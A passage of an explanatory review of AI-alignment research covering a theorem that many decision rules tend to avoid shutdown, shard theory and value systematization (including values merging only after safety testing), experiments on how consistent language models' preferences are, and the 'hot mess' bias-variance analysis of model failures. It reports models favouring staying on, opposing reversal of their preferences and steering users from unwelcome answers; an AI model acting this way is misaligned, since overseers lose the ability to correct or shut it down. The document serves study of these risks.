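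This second reply is weaker than the first. A rule for finding permissions could do a lot of damage, but taking control from people who are trying to prevent it would probably involve unfamiliar steps in a particular order. Training can't have rewarded a rule for every one of those steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to humans, many of whom would plausibly take control over humanity if they could do so securely, perhaps because they have learned that power over others tends to help them. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that humans can also plan, so the example doesn't show what rules could do alone.

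Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems of this kind may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking than a coherent maximiser. They suggest that research on AI that follows heuristics instead of planning might reduce the risk of a takeover without making misuse easier. Following heuristics doesn't guarantee that a system won't seek power, but a system that couldn't plan might still be safer.

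### A theorem that doesn't require optimal choice

Earlier work by Turner and others showed that, for most reward functions in certain simple environments, the best strategy keeps options open and avoids being shut down. A system that follows rules of thumb doesn't find the best strategy, so that result might not apply to it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a more general result that covers many imperfect ways of choosing.

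Suppose the warehouse robot can either switch off or stay on and deliver parcels, tidy shelves or count stock. Each of these four outcomes gets a different score from 10, 6, 3 and 0, so there are 24 ways to assign the scores. The table shows what several decision rules do across all 24.

| Decision rule | Assignments where staying on is more likely | Equally likely | Assignments where switching off is more likely | Average chance of staying on |
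|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest score | 18 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| Pick the lowest score | 18 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| Pick at random among scores of 5 or more | 12 | 12 | 0 | 75% |
| Pick at random, ignoring scores | 24 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Always switch off | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0% |

The first four rules have nothing in common except that they don't treat switching off as special. When we shuffle the scores evenly, each score lands on "switch off" in a quarter of the assignments, so these rules switch the robot off a quarter of the time. The robot stays on the rest of the time, even without a desire to survive or the ability to choose well, because three of its four outcomes require it to be on.

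The theorem makes this precise. Let A be the set of outcomes in which the robot is off and B the set in which it is on. Let θ be the settings that steer the decision rule, which here are the assigned scores, and let p(B | θ) be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in B. The orbit of θ is the set of all the ways to rearrange it. A rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, in each orbit, there are n rearrangements φ₁, …, φₙ that meet these conditions for every θ that makes A more likely than B:

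- Every φᵢ·θ makes B more likely than A.
- Every φᵢ·θ is a setting that the rule allows.
- Two different rearrangements never lead to the same setting, even when they start from different settings that favour A.

Each setting that favours A leads to n settings that favour B, and the last condition ensures that none of these is counted twice. Every orbit therefore contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A, so B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n+1) of the settings.

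For the robot that picks the highest score, each of the three rearrangements swaps the score for "switch off" with the score for delivering, tidying or counting. Six assignments put the top score on "switch off". The three swaps turn them into 18 different assignments that put it on something else. So n is 3, and the share is 18 out of 24, or 3/4.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the result also applies to rules researchers have considered as alternatives to maximising. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, like the third rule in the table. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top tenth of its options. Both optimise less hard than a maximiser, which could prevent some extreme behaviour, but neither removes the tendency to stay on.

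Turner and Tadepalli also argue that the tendency may get stronger as systems become more capable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items while avoiding traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the rewards for items. A better explorer can learn to fetch a sword from another room when swords are worth more than keys. Similarly, an AI system that can't work out how to avoid shutdown won't do so under any reward, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. This argument is partly informal, and they describe some of it as speculation.

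### What the theorem leaves open

Some decision rules are not retargetable, such as the last one in the table, which switches the robot off regardless of the scores. If developers could reliably build a fixed response like this into a capable system, the theorem wouldn't apply to that choice.

It also matters whether the settings steer the robot towards outcomes or towards actions. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If a rule scores the moves directly, shuffling the scores will usually favour one of the other four, and the player will die. The robot with unconnected rules is more like this, since its rules connect situations to movements. Shuffling them would mostly produce a robot that drives into shelves. The theorem is more worrying for shards and planners, because they choose actions for their outcomes.

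Training doesn't shuffle scores evenly, so the figure of three in four isn't a forecast. Developers choose the rewards, and they can reward a robot for accepting shutdown. But if they reward only deliveries, they may make staying on more likely than an even shuffle would, because a robot that is switched off delivers no parcels. The figure also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treat delivering, tidying and counting as a single outcome, "stay on", the guaranteed share falls to a half.

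Staying on is a very mild form of power-seeking. For a robot, choosing to count stock rather than switch off is much less extreme than locking the door to stop anyone reaching the switch. To apply the theorem to the locked door, someone has to show that locking it makes more outcomes available and that the robot can find and carry out that plan.

### Whether shards would merge into one goal

A system that starts out with competing shards might not keep them. According to shard theory, a shard that can plan ahead may steer the system away from situations that activate its rivals. For example, someone who wants to be healthy might walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop. Their desire for sweets is then rewarded and strengthened less often, so the shards that plan ahead may gradually take control.

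*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a more radical change, in which an agent may come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Ngo's human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Similarly, an AI that values both emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people in general. It could keep behaving as before for some time, but it would now do so as a means to gaining influence.

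Ngo describes a conflict between simplicity, which favours one broad value over a long list, and conservatism, which favours keeping existing values. Neural network training supports both, because it tends towards simple solutions and changes a network in small steps. Values can also become narrower. For example, an AI that values resources might end up valuing only money if it gets further training in which money is the only resource. Ngo thinks this narrowing could sometimes help safety, because a hidden bad goal that rarely affects behaviour might disappear.

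Ngo is sympathetic to shard theory but thinks its supporters overlook how much influence a shard can lose. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake could become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it is useful, and start lying. Ngo is therefore sceptical of arguments that AI risk is very unlikely because AI systems will be made of shards.

A commenter on Ngo's essay objects that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z has no reason to start caring about a simple idea W instead just because W covers all three. It might use W to make quick decisions, but it would keep checking them against X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that loves Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy, but only because that helps them both. The commenter thinks humans sometimes forget this distinction and drift towards the broader value, but that an ideal agent wouldn't.

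Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone with a rule against lying and a rule against causing harm may have no way to choose between them, or even to decide what counts as a lie. A broader value can provide a way. The commenter answers that people do choose when their rules conflict, so they must already be weighing them, and that an agent can just add up its values. Ngo thinks this misdescribes people who live by moral rules, because their rules often support different answers to the same case.

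Another participant suggests that an agent could resolve such conflicts by adding exceptions, so that the rule against lying takes priority in some situations and the rule against harm in others. Chess experts seem to learn in a similar way, as their rules become finer and harder to put into words. This weakens Ngo's argument, because a conflict between values can be settled without producing a simpler value, but it doesn't show how a trained system would resolve such conflicts. Ngo calls his account very speculative and thinks AI systems may systematise their values less than humans do, since they have more room to store complicated ones.

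Ngo suggests that new situations could trigger a merger of values, so the merger might happen only after release, when safety tests are over. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what they want from power only after winning the election.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a system could be safe even if its values would lead to disaster under extreme optimisation, as long as it never optimises that hard. Most people's values would probably also produce strange results if someone pursued them without limit, yet most people are safe to work with. On this view, developers need to know how a system will behave with the time, options and power it will actually have, not what its shards would become after endless reflection.

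That is an easier target, but the limit has to hold when the system gets new powers or more time to think. A quantilizer partly meets this requirement by design because it doesn't search for the most extreme option. In a shard-based system, the limit might depend on a balance between shards that further training could upset. Developers would also have a commercial reason to loosen the limit whenever harder optimisation produced better work.

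## How consistent the choices of language models are

A language model's preferences are hard to read from its network, so researchers repeatedly ask it to choose between two things and check whether its answers fit a single ranking. Several groups have done this since 2025. They disagree about how consistent models are, largely because they define contradiction differently.

### Turning choices into a utility function

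Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, began with 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or saving a child from a terminal illness. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, so the result for each pair was the percentage of answers that favored each option.

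They then looked for a utility function that would explain the percentages. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the chance that the language model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. If the parrot's average is one point above that of some other gift, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and tested them on others. Unlike a utility function invented after the fact, this one makes predictions that can fail.

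Mazeika and colleagues also drew three outcomes at a time and measured how often a model's preferences among them went in a circle, which breaks the transitivity axiom. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of cases, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Across 23 models, the rate fell steeply as models became more capable, and it was below 1% for the largest. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their prizes, which is how an expected utility maximiser would value them. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and become more coherent with scale.

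The 1% figure provides limited reassurance, because a model usually values three randomly drawn outcomes very differently. A model that strongly prefers saving a child to owning a parrot, for example, is unlikely to contradict itself about them. A trader looking for a money pump would instead seek out options that the model values about equally.

### Improving one of the options

Someone who prefers a reliable car to a holiday should also prefer an even more reliable car to the same holiday. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) turned this idea into a test. The researchers took descriptions from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model, Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of each. People revised the unclear sets, and another model checked that the versions ran from worst to best. This left 100 "ladders" of seven versions each.

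Each model compared every version with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the version improves. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the curves passed this test, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. However, when the models compared two versions of the same description directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

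The pass rate makes the models look more erratic than they are. A drop from 50% to 48% is enough to fail a curve, even though it doesn't reverse any of the model's usual choices. Each curve also has six steps, so if every step had an independent 92% chance of holding, only about 60% of curves would pass. In about 95% of ladders, a version's position helped to predict choices that the researchers had held out, so the models were responding to the improvements, though unevenly.

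The test is also too lenient because a flat curve passes. A model that always picked the fixed statement, however good the other option became, would score 100%. Sometimes that is reasonable, since no improvement to a parrot should make it preferable to saving a child. But a model can also score high by ignoring the improvements. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues ran with and without written-out reasoning, along with the share of curves that had a statistically clear upward trend.

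| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Clear upward trend, no reasoning | Clear upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

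Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models, but in all six it reduced the share of curves with a clear trend. Some of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore come from flatter curves. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate of any configuration and the lowest share of clear trends. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, so its score is harder to compare with the others.

A version of GLM-4.5 that had not been trained as an assistant had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%. The researchers used its exact probabilities instead of counting 20 answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip makes a curve fail, which probably explains part of the gap.

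Consistency also varied by topic. Without reasoning, the pass rate averaged 68% for questions about life and species and 38% for questions about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but the topics had only four and three ladders, respectively, so the difference could come from the particular descriptions. If the difference is real, a utility function fitted to all of a model's choices would describe some of its values well and others poorly, and the overall accuracy wouldn't show which.

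### Whether capable models contradict themselves less

Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full-sized GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. The researchers suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small one more consistent, but they didn't test this.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found that more capable models made contradictory choices less often. They objected that earlier studies mostly asked models what they would prefer in hypothetical situations. In their experiments, 20 models from ten companies had to carry out the tasks they chose. For example, a model saw two Quora-style questions, picked one, and answered it. Each model made 900 such choices among 200 questions.

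More capable models tended to have circular preferences less often, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect straight-line decrease). However, some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. After the researchers removed the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the correlation based only on the models' rank order was no longer statistically significant.

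The result was weaker on professional tasks from a benchmark called GDPval, where models chose between jobs from different industries. Without the strongly biased models, the correlation was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Capable models are probably more consistent than weak ones about which questions to answer, but this study provides little evidence that the same is true for professional work.

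Position bias has a large effect here because the experimenters shuffled the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option is in effect choosing between the questions at random, so about a quarter of its triples will be circular. If weak models have this habit and more capable ones don't, preferences can seem to become better organised as capability increases, even though only the position bias has changed.

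### Position bias as indifference or contradiction

Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include the biased models, because they consider circular choices incoherent whether they come from a habit of choosing by position or from conflicting values. Mazeika and colleagues argue instead that always answering "A" indicates indifference when a model is allowed to answer only "A" or "B". Their utility functions predicted the models' other choices much better when they averaged the results from both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split.

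Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this habit more directly. They asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected return and how much that return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For seven of the models, the researchers could read the internal score the model gave each letter before answering. At the standard sampling temperature of 1, the difference between two letters' scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other.

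Suppose a model's score for investment X is 0.5 higher than for Y, but the option labelled A gets a bonus of 2, whichever investment it is. When X is labelled A, the gap in favour of A is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the model picks X 92% of the time. When Y is labelled A, the gap is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the model picks Y 82% of the time. Someone who saw only the answers might think the model was indifferent between X and Y. But subtracting the second gap from the first and halving the result removes the bonus and recovers the 0.5. Buchanan and Foster made this correction before they looked for contradictions.

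After the correction, the models always favoured an investment with a higher return and less risk. When they preferred X to Y and Y to Z, 11 of the 12 models also preferred X to Z at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%.

The models did much worse when both letters stood for the same investment. A score of 1 means that a model chose each letter equally often, and 0 means that it always chose the same one. The scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.836, and nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does the investor no harm when the investments are identical. It could matter when two investments are merely close, because a seller would gain by having theirs listed first.

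Adding a third option that was worse than both of the others also changed the models' choices. If a model chooses investment X three times as often as investment Y, adding a worse investment Z shouldn't change that ratio. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models' average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. A score of 0.5 on one comparison means that the odds of choosing X over Y changed by a factor of three. The order of a model's preferences was therefore much more stable than their strength. This is a problem for any method that uses choice percentages to estimate how much more a model values one thing than another.

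These were simple choices between options with two numbers each, which even a crude formula ranks consistently. The near-perfect transitivity scores may not carry over to choices like that between personal freedom and economic growth.

### When the question creates the preference

The most widely discussed claim in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, and would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question format was partly responsible. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries using four possible answers, each of which favoured one country or the other. The answers again produced a ranking of countries. When they added a fifth answer for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

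A forced choice can therefore turn indifference into what looks like a preference. If a model has no preference between two countries, a slight influence, such as how often each appears in its training text, will decide the answer. If the same influence decides every answer, the answers will form a consistent ranking, so a low rate of circular preferences doesn't show that the model cares about the things it ranks.

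The ten-to-one figure also depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers. Mazeika and colleagues gave N lives in a country a utility of a·ln(N) + b, where a measures how much the number matters and b depends on the country. If a is the same for both countries, one life in Japan is worth N lives in the United States when

N = exp( (b_Japan − b_US) / a )

N equals ten when the gap between the two b's is 2.3 times a. A model that strongly favours one country can produce this ratio, but so can a model that favours it only slightly and whose choices depend little on how many people are saved. The second model has a problem, but it isn't a strong bias about nationality.

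Khan and colleagues' result also has limits. It concerns one model, and they averaged answers on a scale, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates. "No preference" may also be a trained response. Developers discourage models from ranking human lives, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. Varying the number of people each option saves could help distinguish indifference from refusal, because a model that values all lives equally should stop answering "no preference" when one option saves more people.

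Neither format detects the preferential gaps discussed earlier. Someone with such a gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album would have to pick one in the first format and would probably tick "no preference" in the second. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but a gap cannot show up when the model must answer "A" or "B".

Khan and colleagues also ran broader tests on five models. On 180 survey questions, they reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. This seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes stayed much the same across seven languages, typing errors and different wordings. They could both be right, because a ranking of hundreds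 of very different outcomes can stay much the same despite many small shifts that might change the answer to one finely balanced survey question.

Instructions in the question can also hide a preference. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they could take one, two or three points. Taking three points also brought an outcome a model might prefer to avoid, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, at a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, taking two points earned the model free time. A model that had preferences about these outcomes should give up points once the stakes were high enough.

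The researchers tested 48 combinations of model and consequence, collecting 50 answers at each severity. They judged only five combinations to show coherent preferences and found no sign of a trade-off in 26. But the instructions set the goal of getting as many points as possible. A model that took three points every time, either because it has no preference against shutdown or because it follows instructions, would show no trade-off even though its choices were perfectly consistent. Finding only five coherent combinations is therefore evidence against stable preferences about shutdown or free time that outweigh an instruction, but much weaker evidence about whether models contradict themselves.

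### Whether preferences affect what models do

Even a consistent ranking might affect only a model's answers to more ranking questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first fitted a utility function to each model's choices about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. These functions predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so by this standard the models were very consistent.

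Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The instructions said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two pieces without seeing the promises.

Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The models were able to do better, since their work won 76.8% of the time when the researchers urged them to make a strong effort, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

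The promised outcome did affect the models' work when it was harmful. The models sometimes refused to write, and what they did write won only 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor. This makes it less likely that the models ignored the promises altogether. Developers had probably trained the models to oppose the harmful causes chosen for the test, so training against harm may affect a model's work in a way that its ranking of countries or policies doesn't.

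Fitted preferences seem to predict what a model picks or recommends better than how hard it works. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

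That could still matter for safety. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models they tested tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. A model with this tendency could do excellent work on every task it accepted and still steer users away from bad news. A choice test could detect this tendency even though a test of work quality would not, provided the model has similar freedom to choose in ordinary use.

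The gap between choices and behaviour also affects attempts to correct a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced political bias and that the effect carried over to new scenarios. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to accept a chosen level of risk. Both experiments show that developers can change what a model picks, but they would still need to check separately whether its advice, refusals and actions also changed.

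The same caution applies to Mazeika and colleagues' more worrying finding that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially strong ones. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. Testing that would require giving a model the chance to do something about the change, instead of only asking which future it prefers.

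## Whether failures are systematic or random

A model that fails in the same way every time may be pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, while one that fails differently each time is more like an unreliable machine. Both kinds of failure can do damage, but developers would need different safeguards against each.

In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherently it behaves. He called this the hot mess theory. If he is right, the failures of a very capable AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the single-minded pursuit of a wrong goal.

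He first tested the idea with a survey, which Hägele and colleagues describe. Four volunteers listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 entries by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, none of whom knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

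This is weak evidence because it consists of eleven people's opinions, and the six who ranked coherence often disagreed. Their instructions also combined several questions, including whether an entity seems to maximise a single fixed utility function and whether it undermines itself. These questions can have different answers. A large company, for example, has hundreds of aims but may still pursue them without undermining itself.

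Even if the conjecture is true, a more intelligent agent could be better at achieving its goals. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently would then have an effective capability of about 50, which is still more than that of a fully coherent agent with a capability of 20.

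### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They split a model's error over repeated runs into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its results vary but their average is right.

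The main models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all recent reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (many academic subjects), 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put ten different sets of example questions before each question and collected three answers with each set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples as well as chance. On the other tasks, they ran the model 30 times.

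A model's answers to the same safety question can vary widely. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it isn't typical.

### What the score means when there are two outcomes

Suppose a model passes a software test with probability p. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so the right result is 1 and the average result is p. A pass is 1 − p away from the average and a failure is p away from it, which gives:

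- Squared bias = (1 − p)²
- Variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)
- Error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p
- Error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1, although both depart from their usual result 10% of the time.

Hägele and colleagues use this calculation for each unit test in SWE-bench. Over a set of tests, the score also depends on how the failures are distributed across the tests. Suppose two models each pass half of all attempts. One always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes each test half the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

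Multiple-choice questions have several wrong answers, which changes the formula. With four options and squared error, a model that is right with probability p scores p if it always makes the same wrong choice, and (1 + 2p)/3 if its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A model that is never right can therefore score anything from 0 to 1/3.

The main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic measure of error instead of squared error. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) works out how this measure behaves when each answer is a single letter. If the model's most common answer is right, error-incoherence is close to 1, however rarely the model errs. If its most common answer is wrong, error-incoherence is roughly the share of answers that differ from the most common one, divided by the share that are wrong. The table applies both measures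 to a question with two possible answers.

| How often the model is right | Error-incoherence, squared error | Error-incoherence, logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | about 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | about 1 |

Graham and colleagues checked this with the original researchers' code. Eight right answers out of nine gave a score of 1.000, while eight identical wrong answers and one right one gave 0.125. Nine answers split evenly among three options, as guessing might produce, gave 0.940. By this measure, the errors of a model that is nearly always right are more incoherent than those of a model that guesses.

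These formulas don't apply exactly to the main results for Claude and OpenAI's models, because Hägele and colleagues asked those models to give a probability for every option. They report the same general pattern when the models answered with a single letter instead.

The score also depends on which answer the researchers count as right. Suppose a model says it would accept shutdown in nine answers out of ten. Under squared error, it scores 0.9 if acceptance is the right answer and 0.1 if refusal is, though its behaviour is the same in both cases. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is erratic in general. A model with a low score may have a stable goal, or it may just repeat the same misconception.

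### Longer reasoning

Across all the models and tasks, error-incoherence increased with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. The formulas above don't account for this increase, because the models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, so a score that depended only on accuracy would have fallen.

But models reason longer about hard questions, so the increase could come from difficulty rather than length. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found a similar pattern when they split the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions.

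The comparison within questions shows that difficulty doesn't fully explain the scatter, but not that longer reasoning causes it. For some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one answer while a long one could support several. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

When the researchers gave models more room to reason by raising the reasoning budget in the models' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The fall was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and naturally long attempts. The researchers suggest that a larger budget may help models notice mistakes and go back, but the companies don't publish how these budgets work.

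Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, formed groups of up to 32, and averaged the probabilities within each group. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from theory, and bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.23.

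Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the answers share. It is also impractical for many actions in the world. For example, if an agent deletes a file, averaging over more attempts won't restore it.

### Larger models

The results for model size and error-incoherence were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long a large Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easier questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest. On the hard questions, bias fell with size about as fast as on the other questions, but variance fell much more slowly. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.

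*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that in most of the paper's experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew, and that the abstract emphasises the exceptions. (The "Hot Mess" research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.) For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how each experiment is weighted, and that size at least doesn't consistently make errors more coherent.

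A rise in the score doesn't have to mean that larger models change their answers more often. Imagine asking two models 100 questions, ten times each:

- The small model gives the same wrong answer every time to 40 questions. It gets the other 60 right eight times out of ten.
- The large model gives the same wrong answer every time to five questions. It gets the other 95 right nine times out of ten.

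The small model departs from its usual answer 120 times and is wrong 520 times, so its error-incoherence on the logarithmic measure is about 0.23. The large model departs 95 times and is wrong 145 times, so its error-incoherence is about 0.66. Although the large model is more accurate and steadier, its error-incoherence is nearly three times as high.

Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the original data. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, they measured how varied each model's answers were, how often two answers to the same question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the model's usual one, and how often a model got a question wrong that it usually got right. All four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They found the same on GPQA.

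The two results are compatible, because Graham and colleagues measured how often models' answers vary, while Hägele and colleagues measured what kind of mistakes remain. But only the latter's results give any support to the idea that larger models are more of a hot mess, mainly because there are fewer questions that they always get wrong. The reanalysis concerns model size, so it doesn't undermine the finding about longer reasoning.

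### Inability and wrong aims

Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

This is a four-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes the bowl 50 times more curved in one direction than in another, so the path to the bottom isn't straightforward.

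The data were 20,000 paths, each 4,096 steps long. Models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict each step, one digit at a time. Each model then started from 4,096 different points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

Bias fell much faster than variance as the models got larger. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of actions. The variance in this experiment differs somewhat from the variance in the others. The models always chose the most likely next digit, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from chance.

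The critique also objects to the interpretation of bias. The smaller models drifted off the path and got stuck, which counts as bias, but they weren't heading for a different target. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a capable system would have the wrong aim. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that this distinction was clear, since a lack of ability can also make a system behave in a particular way. He added that trends measured in small systems have often carried over to much larger ones, so he trusts them more than thought experiments.

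His point about trends is reasonable for predicting how accurate larger models will be, but it doesn't remove the difficulty here. Every path in the training data led to the right point, so the models had no plausible wrong goal to learn. A better test would include a second goal that fits the training data as well as the intended one but differs from it later.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks, because these had clear right answers. But if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will get better at producing it, and the second part could account for most of the remaining error. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward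 in a way the developers didn't intend.

### What the authors changed

The first version of the paper called its measure simply "incoherence". Critics objected that readers would think this meant a model reasons badly or can't pursue a goal, when the measure describes only the make-up of the model's errors. A model that ignores the question and always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent unless that answer was right.

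In the discussion below the critique, one author agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The author added that they hadn't studied how many errors a model makes overall, or whether its errors within a single run are related. The second omission matters for a system that picks a new goal at the start of each run, like the one described earlier.

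The conference abstract by Hägele and colleagues said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, but the revised abstract says that their failures become more incoherent. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. It also notes that hidden or open-ended goals are hard to measure because the method needs well-defined right answers. The revised abstract still predicts that advanced AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

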